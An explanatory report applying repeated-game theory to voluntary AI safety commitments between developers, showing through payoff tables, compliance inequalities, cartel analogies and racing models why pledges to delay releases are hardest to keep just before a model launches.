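# Self-enforcing voluntary AI safety agreements and the test of compliance near a release

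## What it means for a voluntary agreement to enforce itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interests, given how the others would react to a breach. Treaties between states are mostly of this kind, and so are illegal cartels, since no court will enforce a price-fixing agreement. The safety promises of AI companies are similar because they are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no court or regulator is bound to enforce when a company makes them. In 2023, for example, the White House secured eight such commitments from 15 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups these under three duties, the first of which is to make sure that products are safe before public release.

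Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back their next model until it meets a safety requirement, such as passing an outside evaluation. Both models are nearly ready. The companies have no contract with each other, and no agency will fine whichever releases first. Whether they keep their promises depends on what each company gains or loses by waiting, and on how it expects the other to respond if it doesn't wait.

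### Two developers and a payoff table

In game theory, A and B are players, meaning parties whose choices affect one another. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do now and after anything the other player might do.

The payoffs below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two countries deciding whether to pause AI development. They are illustrative and assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both do. The same structure can describe two companies deciding on a release. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

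| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A releases | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by releasing. Releasing is therefore A's best response either way, and because the payoffs are symmetric, the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. The only one in this table is for both to release and get 1.0 each, even though each would get 2.5 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B met only once and neither could react to the other, their promises to hold back would not stop either from releasing.

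Suppose instead that they face the same table with every new generation of models. Gan's countries face it only once; this report adds the repetition. A can now adopt a trigger strategy, holding back as long as B does and releasing early if B breaches. Under the harshest version, A releases early in every later generation, while under milder ones it returns to cooperation after a while. Against the harshest version, B gains 0.7 in the generation in which it breaches (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 in each later one (1.0 instead of 2.5). Whether the later losses outweigh the gain depends on how much weight B puts on the future.

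A threat is useful only if the other side believes it. Nash equilibrium doesn't ensure this, because it allows a player to threaten something it would never do. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories in which somebody has just cheated. The trigger strategy can meet this standard. Once cooperation has collapsed, releasing early is each player's best response to the other's releasing early, so A can carry out the threat without acting against its own interest.

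### The best-response test

A commitment passes the best-response test if, for each party i and at every date t on which the commitment binds,

V_i(comply, t) ≥ V_i(breach, t).

Each V is the party's expected payoff from date t onwards, with later payoffs discounted. The left side of the inequality includes what the other parties would do while party i keeps its word, and the right side includes what they would do before and after they find out that it has broken its word.

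The condition is demanding because it must hold at every date. A company can gain a lot from a three-year pledge overall and still fail the test in the one week when its model is ready but its evaluation is not. That one failure can be enough to undo the rest of the agreement, since rivals who expect it have less reason to make sacrifices beforehand.

Telser (1980) introduced the idea to economics in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. In his account, each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. He applied this to a buyer and a seller, where it limits the sequences of prices that will keep the two trading, and to a group of sellers, where it describes when competing is more profitable than colluding. Telser (1987), a book chapter of the same title, opens with Machiavelli's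 advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith against his own interest. It also explains that no third party judges whether a violation took place or how much damage it did, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering the violation.

The link to equilibrium is slightly older. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the 1974 insight that one can view a game's equilibrium points as self-enforcing agreements. They model the unwritten part of an employment contract as a perfect equilibrium of a repeated game.

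### What the others do now, and what they would do next

One mistake is to treat the other party's conduct as fixed. B is holding back today, so A compares 2.5 with 3.2 and ships. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out where this leads for competing labs. Each lab in the model chooses once what share of its computing power to put into capability research, taking its rivals' shares as given. Suppose they all pledge to adopt the share that is best for them jointly. In the model's illustrative calibration, a racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe (the monthly chance, added up over the development period) by about 0.083. At the pledged share, a month of delay lowers it by only 0.0025, so each lab gains by speeding up and the pledge does not hold. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House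 Accord of September 2026, which sets neither penalties nor a limit on speed. But no lab in the model can respond to a breach, because the shares are fixed once chosen. The result is therefore good evidence that a pledge needs such responses to survive, but it doesn't show whether realistic responses would be enough.

The opposite mistake is to treat the reaction as certain and instant. A then compares 2.5 for complying with 1.0 for breaching, and nearly any worthwhile pledge seems to enforce itself. Real cases fall between these extremes. In Gan's two-country game, a 32 percent chance that the rival finds out in time is enough to lower the expected payoff of a secret advance to 2.5, the same as for complying. Judging whether a real agreement enforces itself requires knowing who would notice a breach, how soon, what they would do about it, and whether they would want to do it.

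Breaches of a voluntary agreement can be hard to notice. Everyone sees a public release, but far fewer people can see whether the evaluation behind it was clean, or whether the company had been using the model internally for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can change their development speed at any moment, and require that neither firm gain from deviating, whatever the two have done so far. When rivals can see a firm's internal capability only after a lag, a longer lag makes deviating more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone can respond. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the 2023 White House commitments and those of the Seoul AI Safety Summit, and finds that their only accountability mechanism is self-reporting without external verification. If that is right, rivals learn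 of a breach mostly from the company that committed it.

If the others do notice a breach, they can usually respond only by withdrawing their own cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches an agreement between states that would use features built into AI chips to verify compliance but not to enforce it. States would comply because they understood that the others would retaliate, probably in part by ceasing to verify and comply themselves. Two companies, A and B, would likely be in much the same position. If A released a model early, B's most obvious response would be to release the model it had been holding back.

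In Gan's table, B would want to carry out its threat, since its payoff is 1.0 from joining the race and 0.6 from sitting it out. But this depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe in Gan's formula for a two-sided race is 60 percent instead of 40, the payoff from joining falls to 0.4, below the 0.6 from waiting. The threat is then empty, and A, knowing this, can breach without fearing B's response. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, adds that the punishers must want to punish as a group as well as individually, or they will overlook the breach and renegotiate.

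### Joining and complying

Self-interest can cause an agreement to fail at two points. The participation condition requires that a party exp  ect to gain from joining. The compliance condition requires that a party that has joined still prefer to comply when complying requires a sacrifice. The best-response test above is about compliance.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements, gives two reasons why compliance is usually harder to secure than membership. A country decides whether to join once, at the beginning, but it decides whether to comply every day. And a country that stays out can expect the others to do less from the start, while a country that joins and then cheats can expect them to keep their promises until they notice. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, found compliance costly and withdrew in 2011.

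Barrett reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an agreement that deters countries from free-riding on it needs nothing more to secure compliance. He reasons that a member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a punishment strong enough to stop members leaving is also strong enough to stop them cheating. Barrett and Harstad seem to disagree because they treat time differently. One of Barrett's two models doesn't include time, and in the other he assumes countries are so patient that one period of undetected cheating hardly matters. Harstad's argument depends on that period. A few weeks of being first may be worth a great deal to a developer with a finished AI model, so Harstad's ordering looks like the better guide to releases.

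The two conditions can conflict, because more monitoring makes both cheating and joining less attractive. In Gan's two-country game, each side gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, and it will join only if its share of the monitoring cost is less than that. Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so an agreement could last, but the parties may not settle on it.

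A party may also have to decide more than once whether to take part in an agreement. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a principal and an agent who make a series of agreements. The agent may be tempted to renege on the current one, and the principal has to find it worth taking part at each new date. A developer that can rewrite its own safety policy has both temptations, since it can break the policy or amend it first and then do as it likes.

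### When a commitment starts to cost something

AI companies promise many different things, and for the purposes of the test it helps to sort the promises by when they become expensive.

Publishing a safety policy takes some staff time and argument, mostly before publication. Afterwards the company has little to gain by breaching, since the document is already out. Running tests takes money and computing power with every model, but the company can plan for this, and it would want many of the results anyway to sell a product that works. The burden jumps if testing has to finish before launch and is running late. Sharing results is easy when they are good but can hurt the company when they are embarrassing or would teach a competitor something useful, and the company often can't know in advance which it will be.

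A company can make and keep a promise to delay or restrict a release with almost no sacrifice until a model is ready or nearly ready. Then the whole burden arrives at once, after the company has spent most of the development money and while its rivals may be about to launch. Of the three duties in the 2023 White House commitments, ensuring safety before release is the most likely to lead to this situation. Security practices and efforts to earn public trust also place demands on a company, but it can spread them out over time.

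So a company might keep nine promises out of ten for years without ever facing the situation the test is about. Barrett quotes the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who made a similar argument about treaties in 1996. They held that states comply so well with their agreements, and need so little enforcement, because they avoid agreements that would demand much of them. A high rate of compliance with easy commitments is therefore weak evidence about compliance with demanding ones.

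### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal models can show which commitments would hold under stated assumptions and which quantities matter most, but their numerical results are less reliable. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values used for survival and strategic control in the two-country model, and the 32 percent figure above depends on those values.

Controlled experiments let a researcher set the payoffs and test whether people comply when the theory predicts they should. The stakes are small and the players are not companies, but the theory could be wrong about behaviour in ways that only experiments would reveal. Harstad notes that laboratory subjects in complex dynamic games often base their choices only on the current state of play. Subjects who do this cannot follow a trigger strategy, which requires them to punish a past breach even if it did not change the current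 state.

Treaties and cartels involve real parties with a lot to lose, but there are few close parallels. Harstad counts the Kyoto and Paris agreements as two data points on global climate cooperation, and therefore turns to theory. Barrett also warns against applying results about states to firms. Firms can write a contract and go to court if their cooperation is legal, and may be unable to negotiate openly if it is illegal.

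The behavior of AI companies is the most direct evidence of whether voluntary safety agreements enforce themselves, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The record is short, and much of it is what the companies chose to disclose. A developer that releases a model on schedule after it passes a safety test has kept its promise, but this doesn't show what the developer would have done if the model had failed.

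## The compliance condition, and why it is hardest to meet just before a release

When two labs interact every quarter, the best-response test reduces to one inequality, which shows why a promise that both labs easily keep for years can fail in the weeks before a launch.

### The condition for two labs

Suppose each lab gets c per quarter if both comply and p if both breach, with c larger than p. These payoffs include everything the labs care about, so the difference between them reflects lower risk as well as money. A lab that breaches while its rival complies gets an extra g per quarter, until the rival notices and responds k quarters later. Both then breach for good. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a lab gives to a payoff one quarter later.

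A lab that always complies can expect

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ).

A lab that breaches today gets c + g for k quarters and p in every quarter after that, which is worth

(c + g)(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k p / (1 − δ).

Complying is a best response if it pays at least as much as breaching. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

g(1 − δ^k) ≤ δ^k(c − p).

The left side is what the lab gains before its rival responds, and the right side is what the lab loses afterwards. Dividing both sides by 1 − δ converts them to present values, the form used for the figures below.

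If c = 10, p = 6, δ = 0.9 and k = 1, a lab that breaches now loses 4 in every quarter from the next one on. The present value of that loss is 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 36, so the lab will comply whenever it would gain less than 36 from a breach.

During development, the promise might require a safety test that the lab could save 5 by skipping. The lab runs the test because skipping it would lose 36 in later quarters. Later the model is ready, and the same promise requires the lab to wait a quarter while outside evaluators finish their work. Shipping now would gain it 50 from revenue, customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, and better terms from investors. Complying is worth 100 (10 a quarter forever) and breaching is worth 114 (60 now and 6 a quarter afterwards), so the lab ships. Its rival is as watchful as before and the punishment is just as harsh, but the gain from breaching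 has risen from 5 to 50.

The discount factor, δ, reflects both impatience and the chance that the two labs will still be in the same kind of contest next quarter. A lab that weights next quarter's money at 0.98, but sees an 8 percent chance that a merger, a new law or a technical upheaval will end the contest first, has a discount factor of about 0.9. With k = 1, the promise holds if δ is at least g / (g + c − p), which is 0.56 for the safety test and 0.93 for the release. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain compliance with a contract as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof uses the one-shot deviation principle, so it only needs to check that no player gains by departing from the plan once. But the result applies to players who repeat the same episode indefinitely, and a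 release quarter differs from other quarters.

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has good measurements of the quantities involved. At a discount factor of 0.95, the future loss would be 76 and the lab would wait. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release and cyberattacks, treats the costs of delay as specific to each lab and release and not directly observable, so it tries a range of values to find where the lab's choice is close. The inequality shows that if the future loss stays about the same from quarter to quarter, a promise will fail first where the gain from breaking it is largest, but it can't show that any particular lab will breach.

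The example also assumes that punishment lasts forever, which favors the agreement. If the labs resumed cooperating after a year of mutual breach, the loss would be 12.4 instead of 36. The threat would still protect the safety test, but it would no longer deter even a fairly small breach worth 15.

### How long a breach stays hidden

The gain from a breach grows with every quarter in which the rival fails to respond. The loss shrinks too, because it starts later. For the same labs, these are the largest gains that the threat can deter:

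| Quarters before the rival responds | Largest gain per quarter that the threat deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 7.6 |

A lab might gain 15 a quarter from a breach, such as letting its researchers use a model it had promised to withhold from them. If the rival responds after two quarters, the lab gains 28.5 and loses 32.4, so it complies. If secrecy delays the response by one more quarter, the lab gains 40.7 and loses 29.2, so it breaches.

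### A foreseen breach undoes earlier promises

Suppose both labs know that their next models will be ready in a year, and both can compare the 50 with the 36. Each then expects cooperation to end in the release quarter.

In the quarter just before it, a lab can save 5 by skipping a test. Normally the loss of 36 in future cooperation would discourage it, but cooperation will end next quarter whatever the lab does, so it skips the test. Its rival can reason the same way. Both labs can therefore expect cooperation to end a quarter earlier than they first thought, which removes the reason to comply in the quarter before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the day they signed. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means solving a game from its last decision to its first.

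The conclusion is too strong for most real cases because it requires both labs to know the release date. Suppose instead that each quarter there is a 10 percent chance of a release in the next. Skipping a test now risks future cooperation with an expected value of 17.1, still far more than the 5 it saves, so the labs keep testing. They stop only if the chance of release is above about 38 percent. An agreement can therefore work well while the next release is distant and its date uncertain. As training finishes and launch plans firm up, a lab has less reason to keep even its small promises. If both labs can predict when that will happen, the unravelling starts again from that point.

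Some promises, such as leaving a published safety policy online, require a developer to give up almost nothing. They don't become harder to keep just before a release, because keeping them doesn't depend on the prospect of future cooperation.

### Promising a shorter delay

The labs could respond by promising a shorter delay. If a 13-week head start is worth 50, and its value is proportional to its length, each week is worth about 3.8. With the other payoffs fixed, the threat of losing 36 is enough to enforce a delay of a little over nine weeks. The labs would do better with a nine-week promise that both keep than with a 13-week promise that both expect to fail, because a promise they expect to keep at release also protects the tests before it.

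Either assumption could fail. If most of the value comes from being first by any margin, even a two-week delay could be too long. The benefits of restraint may also shrink with the delay. If nine weeks of waiting provide only nine-thirteenths of the benefits of 13 weeks, the future loss falls to about 25 while the gain falls only to about 35, and the lab still ships. Shortening the delay helps only if the early weeks of testing provide most of the safety. That seems plausible for tests that look for glaring faults, but less so for research into why a model misbehaves, which might produce nothing useful until it is nearly complete.

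Economists reached the same solution for cartels 40 years ago. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study firms that keep prices high without a contract because cheating would bring back competition (a supergame is a repeated game). Their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the mechanism. At the start of each period, all the firms learn how strong demand is. They then choose their prices at the same time and afterwards see what the others charged. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market. With N firms, it earns nearly N times its share of the cartel's profit, so it gains nearly N − 1 times that share. After that, every firm charges its marginal cost and earns no profit.

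The gain from cheating therefore rises with current demand, but the punishment doesn't, because demand is independent from one period to the next and a firm that cheats loses the average of future profits. Above some level of demand, the firms can no longer sustain the monopoly price. They do best to lower their price until each firm's profit is just small enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. In this version of the model no price war breaks out, because the cartel requires less of its members when they are most tempted to cheat.

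A numerical example shows how much this flexibility can matter. Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.6, and demand is equally likely to be ordinary or high. At the monopoly price, each firm would earn 10 in ordinary periods and 40 in booms. Cheating in a boom would gain a firm another 40, while the future profits at stake are worth at most 37.5, so the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price in booms. If they reduce their boom profits to 30 each, the gain from cheating and the value of future profits are both 30, and the cartel holds.

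If the firms can't trim their price and have to choose between the monopoly price and open competition, they compete in every boom. Future profits then come only from ordinary periods and are worth 7.5, less than the 10 a firm can gain by cheating in an ordinary period, so the cartel collapses in ordinary periods too. Rotemberg and Saloner discuss this all-or-nothing restriction and conclude more generally that it leaves fewer periods in which the firms can collude.

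A release resembles a boom because the immediate gain from breaking the agreement jumps while the future loss from breaking it hardly changes. A pledge to wait for a complete evaluation, however long it takes, resembles the all-or-nothing cartel. A pledge that shortens the wait when labs would lose more by waiting is closer to the flexible cartel. But the public gains when a cartel weakens, whereas it wants restraint from the labs exactly when they are most tempted to break their pledge. An agreement that survives by requiring little near a release may keep the labs in it without making the release much safer.

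The analogy has limits. When Rotemberg and Saloner let firms choose quantities instead of prices, they find cases in which higher demand makes cheating less tempting. Production costs that rise with output can also weaken the temptation, because a cheat then doesn't want to serve every customer its low price attracts. A lab that ships early might similarly lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants its model. Rotemberg and Saloner also assume that demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next. But if a release is unusually valuable because the whole market is growing, future cooperation may also have become more valuable. Evidence from actual industries is mixed, as *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found for manufacturing.

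### Why a sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

A lab may have been sincere when it promised to comply. In the example, mutual compliance was worth 100 to each lab at the start and mutual breach 60, so the lab would have bound itself to comply if it could and if its rival would have done the same. On the day its model is ready, the lab prefers to breach because breaching is then worth 114.

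Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it was best when the lab made it but is no longer best when it falls due, even if the lab's values and patience haven't changed. The promise was useful at the start because it influenced what others did. The rival held back, employees joined, and perhaps a regulator decided to wait. By release day the lab already has those benefits and can't lose them by breaking the promise, so the only reason left to keep it is the effect on what others will do next.

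The money spent on development is also a sunk cost. If the lab has spent 200 building the model, its payoffs are −100 for complying and −86 for breaching, so breaching is still better by 14. A manager who argues that the company must ship because it has spent so much is mistaken. But spending the money does change the decision in another way, because the lab no longer has to pay that cost to get the gain.

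A lab can gain more by breaking a pledge not to launch a finished model than by breaking a pledge not to start the training run. Suppose that launching early would be worth 50, that the run would cost 30, and that there is a one in five chance that the model will disappoint. Before the run, breaking the pledge is worth 0.8 × 50 − 30 = 10, and less if the wait is counted. Once the model works, launching early is worth the full 50, because the lab has already paid for the run and no longer faces the risk that the model will disappoint.

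On release day, a lab can still avoid some costs by shipping, and those costs count in its decision. Interest on loans keeps accruing during a delay, and an unreleased model loses value if competitors are improving theirs. The lab may also need the revenue to pay for its next model. All of these add to the gain from shipping now, so a company can truthfully describe a delay as expensive even though the development budget is irrelevant to the choice.

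### A race in which coming second is worthless

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a more extreme release decision. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human interests, both players suffer the same catastrophe. More time for safety research makes a good outcome more likely, with diminishing returns.

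Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, and I the cost that the first player pays to deploy. If the second player gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the player is first or second, so it cancels out. Suppose π is 0.8, V is 40, D is 200 and I is 10. The first player expects −18 and the second −40, so each player expects to lose by deploying first but to lose more if the other does. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the payoffs fall to −58 and −80, and being first is still better by 22.

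Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a player will want to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5, though it expects to profit only above 62.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 112.5. A worse catastrophe raises the profit and planner thresholds but not the 12.5 at which a player wants to deploy first, so the region grows. If a system is nearly finished and both players have already paid I, that cost no longer affects their choice, and each would rather deploy first for any prize above zero.

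This gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Going first then lowers the chance of losing 200 by 10 percentage points, which is worth another 20. That alone exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even a system with no commercial value to keep its rival from going first. This extra benefit, unlike the rest of the comparison, grows with the size of the catastrophe.

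Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. But the model doesn't really test such agreements, because it compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and leaves out the option of both waiting. If both waited until π reached 0.95, the first player in the example would get 18 and the second −10. Two players with equal chances of being first would each expect 4 instead of −29. The catastrophe does not cancel out of that comparison, since waiting together makes it less likely. Tan explains that the game begins with the race under way, and treats the rival's acceleration as the default, not as a choice that a player could deter. So the model describes what a lab does once it expects its rival to ship, but leaves open whether an agreement can prevent that expectation from forming.

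Tan's first remedy is private liability, which falls only on the player who deploys and so doesn't cancel out. To make that player wait as long as the planner would, the liability has to equal 2D, which is 400 in the example. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin, and recommends smaller amounts as a partial deterrent. The requirement may be overstated, though, because the formula applies the liability only if the system proves unsafe, while the text describes collateral that a player forfeits for deploying without certification, whatever happens next. Collateral of 80 would then be enough, because the player would be certain to lose it. In the earlier two-lab example, where early release brings a gain of 50 and a loss of 36, a certain penalty of 15 would make waiting the better choice.

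The second remedy is to share the prize. If the player who comes second receives 40 percent of it, the prize needed to make a player want to go first rises from 12.5 to 62.5. With an equal split, neither player has a reason to go first.

### Whether release is really the weakest point

The main objection to singling out releases is that a rival sees a launch at once, while forbidden training or internal use can stay hidden for months. The inequality supports this objection. If a breach worth 10 a quarter stays hidden for a year, the lab gains 34.4 and loses 26.2, so it breaches. If a public release is worth 30 and the rival responds within a quarter, the lab loses 36, so it waits, even though the release offers three times as much per quarter as the hidden breach.

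Fudenberg and Koh's result on visibility lags supports the worry about secrecy. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also supports it, finding that when firms can't easily see whether a rival has stopped, a race can turn into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out for the other to quit. In Gan's two-country model, growth in computing power during a pause leaves less time to respond to a secret advance.

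But seeing a breach quickly helps only if the rival can also respond quickly. A rival with a finished model can launch it within days, while one still training its model may have nothing to launch for months. The period k in the inequality runs until the rival responds, so k can be long even when the release is fully public. The lab whose model is ready first is the most tempted to breach and faces the rival least able to respond.

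Even an immediate response may come too late. The inequality assumes that the gain builds up steadily until the rival reacts, but some of the gain from a launch arrives all at once, through customers who sign long contracts or investors who commit their money that week. If the rival responds the same day, the most the lab can lose in the example is 40, the full difference between mutual compliance and mutual breach. A launch that brings in 50 at once is still worth it. Better monitoring would help with hidden training but would not deter this kind of breach.

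Release and internal use are therefore both weak points, and they are connected. A lab that keeps its promise not to launch may use the finished model to speed up its own research while it waits, which gives it part of the benefit of a breach without a public event. An agreement that covers only releases would leave that temptation in place, and might strengthen it because the lab would have a capable model that no customers were using.

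Tan's discussion of monitoring suggests another reason for concern about the final stage, when better information could lead a player to breach the agreement sooner. While neither player is close to deploying, reliable monitoring is reassuring because each can see that the other is not about to win. When one player gets close, the other can see that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan calls this breakout instability.

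### Repeated releases and the belief in a decisive one

A more encouraging objection is that no release so far has been the last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a mid-2026 report on the same data, adds that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

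Frequent turnover helps compliance by reducing the value of a head start. If leading for a quarter is worth 50 and competitors catch up after seven weeks, the gain falls to about 27, below the future loss of 36. Turnover also means there is always another release to cooperate on, so backward induction has no final round to start from.

These figures describe models, however, and one company can hold the lead with several in a row. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, o1 follows o1-mini and o3-pro follows o3, all from OpenAI. Some of the changes may also have been near-ties. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or less than two points every seven weeks, while the 90 percent confidence interval for o1 is nearly three points wide. Leading an index also doesn't guarantee winning customers, who may stay with a familiar product long after a better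 one appears.

Fast turnover can also make developers lose more by waiting. A model that would lead for seven weeks could miss that entire period during a 13-week delay. The delay need not change the ranking of competitors if it binds every serious one, but if one of them has stayed outside the agreement, those inside could give up the lead each time they comply.

Repetition protects the agreement only if the labs expect it to continue. Suppose shipping early would gain a lab only 20. The ordinary future loss of 36 would deter it. Now suppose the lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this release will settle the contest for good, perhaps because the model can automate the research behind its successors. If it does, there will be no later rounds in which to punish the lab. The expected future loss falls to 18, and the lab ships. Even a 45 percent chance would be enough, without counting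 whatever the lab hopes to gain by winning outright.

Tan's model takes this belief to the extreme by assuming that the second player gets almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption, arguing that the winner of such a race would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. The leader has changed rapidly since 2024, which fits that doubt better than it fits a race with a single winner. But these changes are weaker evidence about systems that speed up AI research itself. In the scenario Gan uses for calibration, the second half of the progress from automated coding to systems better than top human experts takes only about three of the 18 months, so a lead of a few weeks near the end would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today.

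Compliance depends on what each lab believes when the model is ready, whether or not it is right, and on what it thinks the other believes. A lab that thinks the release is ordinary may still launch early if it suspects its rival considers the release decisive, because holding back while the rival ships can be worse than shipping at the same time.

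## Models in which rivals slow down without a contract

An early formal model of an AI race did not allow for mutual restraint. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report published as a journal article in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. In the case where capability and safety both range from 0 to 1 and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If there are two teams and both capabilities are known to each, the chance is two thirds,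 because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Since every team chooses only once, none can respond to a rival's haste or reward its restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Whether the firms slow down without a contract depends mainly on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research.

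### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. (This g is a speed, not the gain from a breach.) Racing means developing at speed 1, which takes a firm away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

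There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

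If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability A′, the firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βA′). Its own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r and pay nothing for development. They care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

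One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 without any risk, and each firm's future profits are worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of its initial profit. If both race, profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard rises as they move further past the threshold.

Because the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the real one. In the example, the real hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing together is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, about 14 percent less than pacing together.

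### How dangerous the race has to be

The main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold are now, not on how they got there. Game theorists call these Markov strategies. Whether racing and pacing are equilibria depends on the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
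| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the effective hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer the joint race. Pacing can't last in that case, because either firm can start racing and do at least as well as in a joint race, whatever its rival does.

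The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. Above the cutoff, the leader would rather slow down for a while even though its rival won't. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too.

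Between the cutoffs, a firm wants to slow down only if the other does too. *Racing to Ruin* quotes two company leaders who described roughly this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

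The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so it lies in this middle region. Fudenberg and Koh place one firm on the threshold and its rival 0.1 behind. Suppose the leader paces until the rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader has to race too. The leader's profits are then worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The slowdown provided a short period of safety, but the leader lost its lead. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the leader's profits are worth about 0.370, so it does better by waiting.

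In the simple strategies that support pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a leader waits if it gains by waiting. Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it, pausing if they are slightly above it. A firm that speeds up from a tie can't build a lead, because its rival races as soon as it falls behind. These strategies don't require firms to remember or punish past breaches, so they could work even among players like the laboratory subjects Harstad describes, who often look only at the current state of the game.

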